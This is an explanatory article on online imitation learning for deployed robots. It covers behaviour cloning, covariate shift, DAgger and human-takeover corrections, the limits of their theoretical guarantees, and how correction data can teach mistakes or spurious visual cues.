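# Online imitation learning in deployed robots: the risks of updating a policy while it operates, and what sampled expert labelling can do about them

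## How does a robot go on learning from an expert while it works?

In online imitation learning, a learned controller runs the robot, an expert supplies the right action for situations the robot has actually reached, and engineers retrain the controller on the accumulated data. The controller is called a policy, which is a function from what the robot observes, such as camera images and joint angles, to what it does next. The expert is the person or trusted program whose actions the policy should copy. A label is the action the expert says the robot should take in a given state. This learning can continue after the robot has started its job, on a factory line or in a home.

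The simpler alternative is behaviour cloning, which uses recorded demonstrations and no further expert input. A person performs the task a number of times, the system stores each observation with the action that went with it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy until it reproduces those actions closely. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robot control, give the usual objective for a policy that outputs probabilities:

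L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(a | h, g)]

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, a for an action the expert took, h for the observations up to that point, g for the task, and E for an average over the demonstrations. The loss L falls as the policy π gives more probability to the expert's actions. It covers only states that appear in the demonstrations.

That omission matters once the robot moves. Suppose an operator trains an arm to push plugs into sockets, and in every demonstration brings the plug down squarely over the socket, so every recorded image shows it there. The policy copies this well but imperfectly, and on one attempt the gripper ends up three millimetres to the left. The wrist camera now gives a view that no demonstration showed. The policy still outputs an action, but its training offers little guidance for this position, and the arm may drift further left, to a view even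 less like the demonstrations. Three millimetres is a large error in this kind of work. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control*, used a tolerance of 0.1 mm in their simulated sockets, and they warn that small deviations can cause excessive force, jamming or damage.

Covariate shift is the difference between the states a policy trained on and the states it meets when it acts. A robot's actions change what it sees next, so a small mistake leads to unfamiliar states, where it makes further and larger mistakes. This process, called compounding error, increases the covariate shift. A spam filter does not have this problem, because misjudging one message does not change which message arrives next.

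Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, trained a small drone to fly through woodland by imitating human pilots. The pilots steered around trees early, so most of the training examples showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller steered less precisely, and the drone sometimes headed directly for a tree, closer than the pilots had ever come. It then needed a hard turn to avoid the tree, but the demonstrations contained none.

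More demonstrations of the same kind do not always help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a steering controller for a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were nearly all alike, so the controller learned nothing from them about recovering from a mistake.

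### The DAgger loop

Their remedy was to collect labels in the states that the policy itself reaches. The method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), is still the standard one, and it runs as follows:

1. The expert performs the task. The system stores every visited state with the expert's action, and a learning algorithm fits a first policy to these pairs.
2. The robot carries out several rollouts with the current policy, a rollout being one run of the task from start to finish.
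3. The expert labels every state that the robot visited, whatever the robot actually did there.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones. The dataset only grows.
5. The algorithm fits the next policy to the whole dataset, and the loop returns to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, the designers compare all the policies on validation data and keep the best, which need not be the last.

In the early rounds, the expert can share control with the policy. At each time step of round i, the robot executes the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the policy's with probability 1 − βᵢ. The expert labels the state either way. Usually β starts at 1, which makes the first round a plain demonstration, and then either shrinks from round to round or drops straight to zero. The expert shares control because a policy trained on very little data makes mistakes that lead to states a better policy will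 never visit, and labels from those states are mostly wasted.

The schedule for β made a modest difference in the second game that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tried, Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030 per stage when β was halved each round, against 2,980 when it fell to zero after the first round. With the immediate drop, Mario was stuck at the same obstacle in much of the early data. With halving, the expert's occasional moves freed him and produced more varied states. Learning was clearly slower when β fell by only a tenth each round, which left the expert in control for longer.

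In the racing game, β dropped to zero after the first round, so the learned policy did all the driving from then on. Each round added one lap of about 1,000 labelled states, and after 15 rounds the policy no longer fell off the track. Ross and colleagues also proved a bound on DAgger's errors under assumptions about the learner and the task.

### Three ways of getting the expert's input

In DAgger, the expert labels every state the robot visits, which is much more work for a person than for a program. According to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the expert was usually another algorithm for this reason. When the expert is human, designers can have the person label recorded states, let the robot ask for help, or let the person take over.

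Labelling recorded states is closest to the original procedure. The expert watches a finished rollout and indicates what the robot should have done at each point. Some systems still do this. *VR-DAgger* (2026), a virtual-reality system for teaching dexterous robots, has a mode in which the operator annotates selected segments, such as those where the policy was uncertain, and does not have to supervise whole episodes as they happen.

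When the robot requests help, a measured quantity triggers the request, or query. The insertion policy of Huang and colleagues predicts contact forces along with its motions. A detector compares predicted with measured force fifty times a second. If the gap passes a threshold, the arm pauses and goes slack, and a person guides it through a short correction. Nobody has to watch continuously, so in principle one expert can look after several robots.

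In human takeover, a person watches the robot and decides when to take control. The usual form is human-gated DAgger, which Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (*HG-DAgger*, 2018) developed for driving. The gate is the rule or person that determines when the expert acts, in this case the driver. When the driver judges that the car has entered an unsafe region, the driver steers it back and presses a button to return control. The states and actions recorded during this period of human control, called an intervention, are correction data, and only these go into the training set.

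Later systems have refined the handover from robot to operator. In the robot-hand system of *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), the operator can return the robot to where it was up to five seconds earlier before taking over, so that the correction begins before the error has grown. The software then blends the robot's own commands for the hand into the operator's over two seconds, so that the hand doesn't jump.

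### Why robotics mostly uses takeover

People label a continuous motion poorly when they are not performing it. In Ross and colleagues' drone experiments, the pilot moved a joystick to show the correct command while the policy flew the drone. The joystick did not control the drone, so the pilot could not see the effect of his commands and tended to turn too hard. He also labelled late, because he had to react to unexpected swerves. Ross and colleagues eased the problem by drawing a line on the screen to show roughly where the current command would lead, and by having the pilot label a replay at one-third speed.

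Switching control at random between the person and the policy does not solve the problem. Kelly and colleagues argue that people rely on feedback to steer, and that the controls seem to lag when authority switches back and forth. A person who senses this loss of authority tends to overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when they try to steady an aircraft and make it oscillate instead.

The most direct measurement comes from Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then expanded them into two separate training sets, one by adding 40 more demonstrations and the other by using a mouse to label half-speed video of 40 attempts by the robot. Policies trained only on demonstrations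 succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on video labels about 40%. In a follow-up, five of the students drove the arm themselves and then tried to reproduce their own commands in the labelling interface. The correlation between their original commands and their labels was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

The comparison shows a weakness of after-the-fact labelling, but it does not test takeover, because nobody in the study took over from a running policy. Some of the 20-point gap may also have arisen because the robot's own attempts led it into positions that required harder manoeuvres. The low correlations are better evidence about labelling itself, but they come from only five people.

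Arms with many joints make the difficulty worse. A person can relabel driving data with a steering wheel, but in *RoboCopilot*, Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025) see no obvious way to relabel a recorded manipulation trajectory, partly because each action has so many dimensions. Their two-armed robot has 20 degrees of freedom. Instead, the operator takes over through a pair of motorised replica arms. These track the robot's movements, so the operator can grip them and carry on from the robot's current position.

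Requests from the robot avoid the relabelling problem, but Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning from Interventions* that answering sporadic requests in real time is more tiring than controlling the robot for an uninterrupted stretch. They add that switching control between the robot and the person can make the motion unstable. They consider it natural for the person to take over when needed, because a human teacher supervises an apprentice in a similar way. Taking over also lets the person stop an accident.

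Early direct evidence that takeover produces better policies was limited. Kelly and colleagues ran an on-road test using a real car and simulated obstacles. The human-gated policy had no collisions or road departures, the DAgger policy had one of each, and behaviour cloning had one collision and six departures. They caution that the test included too little driving to be statistically conclusive.

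### Updating between rounds or during a session

Systems also differ in when the robot starts using the new policy. A round-based update collects data with a fixed policy, then retrains it and installs the new version. An in-session update retrains and replaces the policy during the same period of operation. Either way, the robot receives a checkpoint, a saved version of the policy that engineers can install or restore. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an in-session system that produces a new checkpoint after every five successful episodes. The robot switches to the new checkpoint only between episodes.

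Round-based takeover is now used on large models. *DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clothes-folding system from the appliance maker Midea. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, a single large network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for two arms. The model first learned from about 5,000 hours of recorded two-armed manipulation. The team then let it fold real garments while an operator watched. When the robot got into an unsafe, unstable or clearly poor state, the operator took full control, returned the cloth to a workable state and handed control back. The system recorded new training data only during these interventions. After each round, the team added this data to the training set and continued training, and the final policy learned from all rounds.

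The finished model had to pick an item out of a basket, spread it on a table and fold it within five minutes. In 20 trials each with shirts, skirts, trousers and towels, it succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.3% for π0, an existing model that the team adapted to the same tasks. It is unknown how much of that gain came from the corrections, because the two models also differ in architecture and earlier training, and Su and colleagues report no version of DeMaVLA trained without the corrections.

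### Two risks

Updating a policy while the robot works can make it worse, even with more data. Retraining can change the policy's behaviour in states that nobody corrected. In the simulated driving tests of Kelly and colleagues, DAgger's results became unstable in the later rounds even as the number of labels grew. They suspect that the labels got worse as the human driver had less control over the car. Continual training can also erase earlier skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. DAgger's last step offers some protection because it keeps the best policy, which may not be the newest, but this only works if someone tests each version before the robot uses it.

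The other risk is that the robot does harm before the label it needs arrives. DAgger learns from the states the policy reaches, and for a poor policy those include collisions. The drone pilots could seize control or force an emergency landing, which prevented many crashes but also kept the most dangerous situations out of the training data. Takeover also depends on a person reacting quickly, and Kelly and colleagues say that their method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot recognise an unsafe situation and respond in time.

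## What does the theory guarantee while the policy is still changing?

Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger produces at least one good policy if the learner and the task meet certain conditions. This guarantee is stronger than the one for behaviour cloning, but it does not cover every policy DAgger produces, so a robot that always runs the newest version could be running a bad one.

### Why cloning errors can grow with the square of the task length

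Suppose that a task takes T steps and that each step costs between 0 and 1, so a run can lose at most T. A policy trained by behaviour cloning disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states in the demonstrations. At each step, the chance that the policy makes its first mistake is at most about ε. That mistake may take the robot to states that no demonstration covered, and in the worst case every step from then on costs 1. There are T opportunities for a first mistake, each with probability ε and a cost of up to T, which gives the bound

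J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of a run, π the learned policy and π* the expert. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra loss can reach 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, the largest possible loss. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 for a task of 100 steps and 40 for one of 200 steps.

The bound overestimates the loss, because a mistake at step 90 can spoil only the last few steps. If a policy has a 1% chance of erring at each step and never recovers, it loses about 37 of 100 steps on average. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If the program errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 items when it must use its own output instead, because a wrong item makes the following items wrong until another error cancels it. For small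 ε, the number of mistakes in this example grows with the square of T, so no general proof can improve on the quadratic rate.

### Why DAgger's bound is linear

DAgger's bound depends on the recovery cost u, the most that a run can lose if the policy makes one mistake and the expert acts from then on. The derivation of the bound uses a series of hypothetical runs in which the policy acts first and then hands over to the expert. The expert controls all of the first run, and the handover comes one step later in each subsequent run, until the policy controls the whole run.

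Moving the handover by one step adds a single decision by the policy, after which the expert takes over. If the policy chooses the expert's action, nothing changes. If it chooses another, the run loses at most u. When the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that it reaches itself, each move adds at most uε on average, and T moves add up to

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra loss is at most u. If the expert can repair any mistake with a loss of at most 3, the extra loss is at most 3 out of 100. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as high as 100, and the bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

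Using 0.01 in both calculations favours DAgger, because ε is the error on states the expert visits in the first bound and on states the policy visits in the second. The policy's states are usually more varied and harder to fit.

### No-regret learning

The linear bound requires a policy that imitates the expert well in the states the policy itself reaches. Engineers cannot collect those states in advance, because every retraining changes them. Ross and colleagues solved this problem with a result from online learning, which studies learners that repeatedly make a choice and then find out how good it was.

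Regret is the learner's average loss minus the average loss of the best single choice that it could have kept to throughout, judged in hindsight. A commuter who tries a different road each morning has low regret if the average journey took hardly longer than it would have on the best single road. A method is "no-regret" if this difference is sure to shrink to zero or below as the rounds go on. For N policies π₁ to π_N, the condition is

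(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min_π (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π) ≤ γ_N, where γ_N goes to 0 as N grows

In DAgger, ℓᵢ measures disagreement with the expert in the states that policy i visited. The first term is therefore the average error of the policies, each on its own states. The second term is the error of the single policy that best fits the data from all the rounds. If that error and the regret are both small, the policies' average error is small too, and at least one policy must do at least as well as that average.

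DAgger picks the policy that best fits all the data so far. This rule is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola as the policy's parameters move away from their best values. The kart controller of Ross and colleagues met this condition because it was a linear function of the image, trained with a regularised squared error. Deep neural networks generally do not meet it. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* that such networks have often done well with DAgger-type training, but this evidence is empirical and no theorem guarantees the result.

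The bounds are also a poor guide to how much data a robot needs. With a fixed number of rollouts per round, one version of the theorem requires on the order of u²T² rounds, which is 10,000 for T = 100 and u = 1, before other factors. The racing kart needed only 15 rounds, with laps of about 1,000 steps. The theorem also takes the training error on the collected states as given. Gao and colleagues similarly point out that the improved bounds depend on a low loss being achievable in the visited states and do not guarantee good performance from a finite dataset.

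### The premises on a working robot

The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, or a policy drawn at random from it, but not the last one. Suppose training produces 20 policies, of which the first 19 have zero loss and the newest has a loss of 20 per run. The average loss is 1, but a robot running the newest policy incurs the full 20. In-session systems such as that of Gu and colleagues keep switching to the newest checkpoint, so the guarantee does not cover the policy they are running at any given moment.

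Finding the best policy requires testing all the candidates fairly. Cheng and Boots (2018) write in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* that designers must either collect enough data in every round or store all the policies and compare them later on another large dataset. This is inconvenient, so practitioners often use the last policy instead, and several have reported good results.

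Mistakes made during learning hardly count in this analysis. The theorem describes how the chosen policy will perform afterwards, and earlier losses enter only through an average, so many good runs can offset a disastrous one. That is reasonable for a racing game that puts the kart back on the track after each fall. It is less reasonable for a factory line, where a socket that the robot breaks in an early round stays broken in later ones.

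The proof also assumes that every rollout starts afresh, as the kart does when it is returned to the track. Each run begins from the same range of starting situations and lasts T steps. A household robot that breaks a jar has to start its next task with glass on the floor, so guarantees for robots that work without restarts need a separate analysis.

The proof also assumes that the expert labels the states the policy visits. Human-gated systems do not meet this condition because the expert does not label the policy's decisions just before a takeover, or those during the long stretches when the expert sees nothing wrong. The average training loss then no longer measures the policy's error on the states it visits, so low regret no longer guarantees good performance.

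Even when the labels are complete, the expert who gives them may change. Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues point out in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor* (2020) that DAgger and similar methods assume a fixed expert, whereas a person doing an unfamiliar task improves with practice. They proved regret guarantees for an expert whose labelling changes but eventually converges. The guarantees compare the learner with the best policy as judged by the expert's final labels, even though the learner trains on earlier ones. They do not cover an operator whose habits keep changing, or a rota of operators who disagree.

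Easy recovery is a demanding condition because u is a maximum over every state the policy reaches and every action it could take there. A single irreversible action therefore sets u for the whole task, even if the robot can easily undo its usual mistakes. Ross and colleagues expect u to stay small when the expert can return, within a few steps, to about where it would have been without the mistake.

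The no-regret condition can fail too. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, studied tasks with a finite set of actions in which no available policy matches the expert exactly. They constructed one in which any learner that picks a single available policy per round does badly in every round. With 100 steps, each policy has a loss of at least 0.99 on the states it reaches itself, while some fixed policy would have averaged at most 0.5 on the same data. The learner's average regret therefore never falls below 0.49.

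Li and Zhang avoid this by letting the learner mix policies, choosing one at random at each step of a run. This restores the guarantee, but random switching can cause problems in practice. Ross and colleagues used the kart game to test an older method that also mixed policies at random. After 20 rounds, the kart still fell off the track about twice per lap. They attributed this partly to occasional bad random choices.

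### How retraining can make each policy worse

More data can make each new policy worse even when the expert never errs and the learner fits the labels perfectly. Cheng and Boots showed this for value aggregation, a family of methods that includes DAgger. Their example has two steps, and the policy is a single number x, which it uses as its action at both steps:

- The system starts at 0. The first action moves it to 10x.
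- The second action should equal the current state, so a run costs (10x − x)², or 81x².
- The expert always chooses the action equal to the current state, so its label for the second step is 10x.

The best policy is x = 0, which has zero loss. Suppose training starts at x = 1. This policy moves the system to state 10, which the expert labels 10, so the next policy is x = 10. That policy moves the system to state 100, which the expert labels 100. The third policy is x = 55, the average of the two labels, because that value fits them best.

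| Round | Policy x | State reached and expert's label | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 81 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 8,100 |
| 3 | 55 | 550 | 245,025 |
| 4 | 220 | 2,200 | 3,920,400 |

The first policy remains the best, and DAgger's final selection step would return it, but a robot that always installed the newest policy would get worse every round. Expert demonstrations would ideally give x = 0, but even a rounding error of 0.001 would grow by the same factors. The example does not contradict the theorem of Ross and colleagues, because no single value of x fits all the labels, and their bound allows a large loss in that case.

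Whether this can happen depends on the ratio θ = β/α. β measures how much the slope of the training loss changes when a slightly different policy collects the data. α measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and so how precisely the data determine the policy. In the example, β is 20 and α is 2, so θ is 10.

Cheng and Boots proved that if θ is below 1, the policies converge, and the last one performs about as well as the policy class allows on the states it reaches. With θ = 0.5 in the same example, the policies are 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, approaching 0. If θ is above 1, the policies may diverge, though not necessarily in every task.

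Convergence can still be slow. The bound on the last policy's excess error shrinks in proportion to N^(2θ−2), where N is the number of rounds. At θ = 0.5, it halves when the number of rounds doubles. At θ = 0.9, halving it takes 32 times as many rounds. These figures assume unlimited data in each round. If the robot collects only a small, fixed amount of data per round, the bound includes a further error that more rounds do not remove. The guarantee is therefore weaker for a robot that updates frequently from a few episodes at a time.

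The example is artificial, since its policy cannot see the state and so cannot copy an expert who reacts to it. A policy that could observe the state would learn the rule at once. But robots face milder versions of this problem when a camera misses something the expert can see. Contact tasks may also have a high β, because a slight change in how a plug approaches a socket can determine whether it slides in or jams. Neither β nor α is easy to measure for a large neural network on a real robot.

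Cheng and Boots offer two ways to bring the ratio below 1. One is to let the expert act at random steps throughout training, instead of phasing the expert out. With θ = 2 and T = 100, their formula has the expert take more than 99% of the steps. This amount is sufficient, and less may work, but the formula is of little use to anyone who wants the robot to act alone.

In the other, more practical remedy, the designers add a term to the training loss that keeps the policy close to the expert, for example by retaining a share of the original demonstrations in every update. The weight of this term must exceed θ − 1, so in the example the demonstrations would have to count more than nine times as much as the new data. This raises the bound on the remaining imitation error. If the policy class can copy the expert closely, that error is still small, and the designers can use the last policy without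 testing the whole sequence.

Lee and colleagues approach the same problem with a stricter measure, dynamic regret, which compares each policy with the best possible one for its own round instead of comparing all the policies with one fixed policy over all the data, as ordinary regret does. In their example, a car that must follow lanes and avoid collisions can do the first well and the second badly, yet still have low ordinary regret because it does well on average. Low dynamic regret means the car imitates about as well as its policy class allows in the situations it meets.

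In simulated pole balancing and walking, Lee and colleagues found that training sometimes never converged. They made the policies converge by adjusting the strength of regularisation during training. However, Li and Zhang showed that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm in their framework can always achieve low dynamic regret.

### When behaviour cloning is enough

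Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that a robot does not need an interactive expert in an important class of problems. They measure data in whole labelled trajectories, so a demonstration of T steps counts the same as a rollout of T steps that the expert labels throughout. By that measure, no interactive method can improve in general on behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual objective for a policy that outputs probabilities.

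For n demonstrations, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ the policy loses at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward of a run and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. If each step is worth up to 1, R equals T, so the loss grows in proportion to T and not to its square. Foster and colleagues also constructed a task with two states, two actions and two possible experts, in which any method, interactive or not, must lose at least some constant times T/n. The recovery cost in that task is only 1, so easy recovery does not rescue the interactive methods.

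This is compatible with the older quadratic bound. If runs last 100 steps, a policy that errs in 1% of steps might fail throughout one run in a hundred, for an average loss of only about 1 per run. It might instead make one mistake in most runs. The loss can then be far higher, but most demonstrations would contain a step where the policy disagrees with the expert, and training would have corrected the policy. The quadratic bound combines the worst error rate with the worst spread of errors, which do not occur together under the conditions of Foster and colleagues.

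Those conditions matter for robots:

- The policy class must contain the expert, so that some setting of the parameters reproduces its behaviour.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step. Most learned robot policies do. If each step has its own separate policy, interaction can help.
- The expert must always choose the same action in the same state. If the expert's choices vary, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of T again, but interaction does not solve that in general either.

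Foster and colleagues also found special cases in which interaction helps a great deal. In one, the expert's first action follows a complicated pattern, but the second action can easily correct for any first action. Behaviour cloning has to learn the whole pattern, while DAgger needs to learn only the correction. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, and they expect interaction to be useful in practice for reasons that depend on the problem. Their results also depend on how they measure labelling effort. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that interaction can beat behaviour cloning when effort is measured per labelled state and recovery is easy.

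Robots usually choose from a continuous range of actions. A learned steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly, so counting every difference as a mistake would put ε near 1 and make the bounds T²ε and uTε useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that the result of Foster and colleagues does not carry over to such control problems, because it requires the learner to match the expert more closely than it can there.

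They also proved that the errors can grow exponentially with T, even in a stable system, where disturbances normally die out. Their proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Each has an expert whose behaviour keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would imitate the experts poorly. A learner that fits the demonstrations with a smooth, deterministic policy therefore risks destabilising one of the systems.

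The result applies only to learning from demonstrations alone, and even then simple behaviour cloning works if the expert visits a sufficiently wide spread of states. In simulations, Simchowitz and colleagues also reduced the error with two techniques common in robotics. One has the policy predict several actions at once, and the other uses a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. If the system itself is unstable, however, no method that learns only from demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in the error.

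### Three regimes of covariate shift

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) offers a more practical way to decide when a robot needs an interactive expert, based on whether the policy class can represent the expert and whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy will reach.

| Regime | Can the policy class represent the expert? | Do the demonstrations cover the policy's states? | What the robot needs |
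|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required with enough data | Behaviour cloning |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if sometimes rarely | Demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | An interactive expert |

In the middle regime, the policy visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. Behaviour cloning then loses at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. With T = 100, ε = 0.01, C = 5 and u = 3, the bound is 15 instead of 100. Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator to find out which states it reaches, then giving more weight to the demonstrations from those states. If the estimates are accurate, this removes the factor C without any new labels. Reweighting cannot help in states the expert never visited, because there are no demonstrations from them.

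One example of covariate shift is a car that learns to brake at a yellow light. In the recorded drives, the previous action nearly always predicts the current one, since a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. The learned policy relies on this pattern, so if it brakes by mistake, its previous action is now braking and it brakes again. The same policy can score very well on recorded drives and still get stuck on the road.

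Many standard tests do not reveal this problem. Spencer and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train policies for seven common simulated control tasks, with 25 expert runs for each task. On nearly every task, the policy scored within the expert's margin of error. In two-legged walking it scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496, though the gap was larger on a four-legged task, at 3,353 against 4,186. They conclude that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime, so good results on them are weak evidence that a deployed robot can do without corrections.

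Robots often leave the easy regime because the expert sees more than they do. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, studied an arm that pushes objects aside until it can grasp a target. The expert was a program that knew the position of every object, while the learned policy had to work even when the arm blocked the camera's view. They trained one policy on 26,373 labels from the expert's own runs, and another on the same number of labels from states that a learned policy had reached. The first succeeded in 66.7% of 511 simulated test scenes and the second in 87.8%.

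Even with extra demonstrations, the policy trained only on the expert's runs reached 78.8% success, while DAgger reached 90.7%, with 111,555 labels each. Because the number of labels was equal, this is strong evidence that labelling the learner's own states helps. All the training took place in simulation, so the comparison does not test learning during operation. Most of DAgger's gain came in the first round, which raised success to 87.1%. The next two rounds added 2.0 and 1.7 points, and neither gain was clearly distinguishable from chance.

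## How can corrections teach the wrong behaviour?

The guarantees above treat each new label as the right action for its state, but recordings of real corrections also contain mistakes and incidental details. Suppose the arm in the plug example drifts left, strikes the rim of the socket and keeps pushing until the operator takes over, lifts the plug, lines it up and inserts it. The recording includes the drift and the pushing against the rim as well as the repair. It also captures the background and lighting of that afternoon, the operator's cautious pace, and a lift that made sense only because the plug had jammed. Training can pass any of these on to the policy, even if the operator stepped in at exactly the right moment.

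### The seconds before a takeover

When a system saves whole episodes, the dataset includes the policy's own actions as well as the operator's. If training treats every stored action as a label, the policy becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led the operator to take over. Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, call these actions the failure prefix. They argue that it does further damage when it is in the same episode as the correction, because the policy can learn the mistake as the trigger for the correction and so treat it as a necessary step in the task.

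The policy copying mistakes is probably a bigger problem than mistakes triggering its later actions, because the policy in this study receives only the current camera images and cannot react to a mistake that has left no visible trace. It can still copy the wrong actions. Where a good and a bad action follow nearly the same image, it may also learn an action between the two.

Liufu and colleagues tested this on a two-armed robot that folds a towel. They had 200 expert demonstrations and 50 recovery episodes, in which a person deliberately put the robot in a bad state and steered it back to success. In some trials a person disturbed the robot once, for example by moving an object or making its grip slip.

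| Training data for towel folding | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 40% | 20% |
| Demonstrations and whole recovery episodes | 0% | not tested |
| Demonstrations and repairs only | 40% | 20% |
| Four times the recovery data, whole episodes, no value labels | 20% | 20% |
| The same data with value labels | 70% | 70% |

Adding whole recovery episodes reduced success from 40% to zero. When the team kept only the repair from each episode, success returned to 40%, so the repairs neither helped nor harmed on this task. They helped more on other tasks. Average success over four tasks, which included pouring water and tidying a desk, rose from 25.0% with demonstrations alone to 42.5% with the repairs added.

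Value labels let the policy use the bad stretches without copying them. Each frame carries a number between 0 and 1, which the policy receives as an extra input. Successful demonstrations and repairs get 1, and actions that led into trouble get 0. For a failed run that nobody rescued, the label at time t of a run of length T is

v = V · (1 − t/T)³

where V estimates how close the run came to successful ones. Halfway through, the label has fallen to an eighth of V, so the early approach keeps some credit and the final breakdown keeps almost none. During training, the policy learns which actions go with high and low numbers. On the robot, the number stays at 1.

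The last two rows of the table share the same data and starting point, so the rise from 20% to 70% comes from the value labels. The effect was smaller in a separate check with 30 trials per setting, where the policy folded the towel 22 times with the input at 1 and 14 times with it at 0. The input changes the policy's behaviour, but it does not cleanly separate good actions from bad ones. Value labels also need plenty of data. With the original 50 recovery episodes per task, the full method averaged 40.0% over the four tasks, slightly below the 42.5% from the repairs alone. Under disturbance, it scored 30.0%, compared with 37.5% for the repairs alone.

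These tests are small, with ten trials per task in the main comparisons. If the two policies were equally good, a gap as large as four successes in ten trials against none in ten would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The drop to zero is a reason for caution about raw recovery data, but ten trials are too few to measure the size of the drop precisely.

Larchenko (2026), in *Learning to Fold*, used a simpler remedy in the LeHome Challenge, a competition in folding clothes with two robot arms. In the real-robot round, Larchenko corrected the policy by takeover. The software recorded who was in control of each frame and set how often training would use it:

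- Frames under human control got the highest weight.
- Frames under the policy's control, far from any takeover, got a low weight.
- In the five seconds before a takeover, the weight fell steadily to zero.

At the 20 commands a second used in that round, the fade covers about 100 frames, or five seconds, per takeover. The reasoning is that a takeover marks a recent failure, so training should least reinforce the actions just before it. Larchenko had no learned estimate of success on the real robot and calls the scheme a deliberately crude substitute for one. A fixed window only approximates when the error began. If the sleeve slipped ten seconds before the operator reacted, the first half of the mistake keeps its weight.

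The solution came second in the real-robot final, with 865 points to the winner's 895. The scheme is therefore compatible with a strong policy, but the result does not show how much the fade contributed, because Larchenko made few formal comparisons and changed many other things at the same time.

### Cues that have nothing to do with the task

Corrections often come from a different day, place or operator than the demonstrations. If a visible difference between the two sources also predicts the action, a policy can learn to rely on that difference instead of learning the task.

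Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, ran into this problem while teaching a two-armed robot to fold a cardboard box. Their large pretrained policy, ABC-DiT, could not do the task. They fine-tuned it on ten hours of demonstrations, recorded under a strict procedure so that all operators worked alike, but it scored only 24%. The policy seemed to have learned the order of the steps, but it failed at the small adjustments between them. The team therefore turned to human takeover and collected 1 to 1.5 hours of data in each round.

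Allshire and colleagues recorded demonstrations inside a cage with white walls on three sides, but recorded corrections without the cage, so the background differed between ordinary folding and corrections. A policy can then lower its training loss by linking the open background to corrective movements, whatever the state of the box. The researchers report that training on the corrections alone let the policy exploit such links and made it worse.

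Whole episodes weaken the link, since they also show ordinary folding without the cage. But most of each episode is the policy's own work, which dilutes the corrections. The team settled on a fixed mixture for each round:

- 80% of the training data came from the previous round's data.
- 10% came from the new interventions.
- 10% came from the rest of the new episodes.

Interventions made up about 30% of the new recordings in the first round and 15% in the second, but they always received half of the weight given to new data. Each intervention frame therefore counted for more as interventions became rarer, rising from about 2.3 times the weight of a frame of the policy's own driving in the first round to 5.7 times in the second.

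Allshire and colleagues report that this mixture worked better than whole episodes or interventions alone, but they give no success rates for the alternatives. They say the cage is only part of the reason. The explanation is plausible, but a direct test would record the interventions with and without the cage and compare the resulting policies.

Policies can detect much fainter cues than a missing cage. Larchenko trained a folding policy in simulation on camera images shrunk directly from 640 × 480 to 224 × 224 pixels. When the software shrank them first to 320 × 240 and then to the final size, a person could hardly see the difference, yet success in simulation dropped significantly. The policy's internal predictions distinguished the two kinds of image perfectly. An operator who checks that corrections look like the demonstrations could easily miss such a difference.

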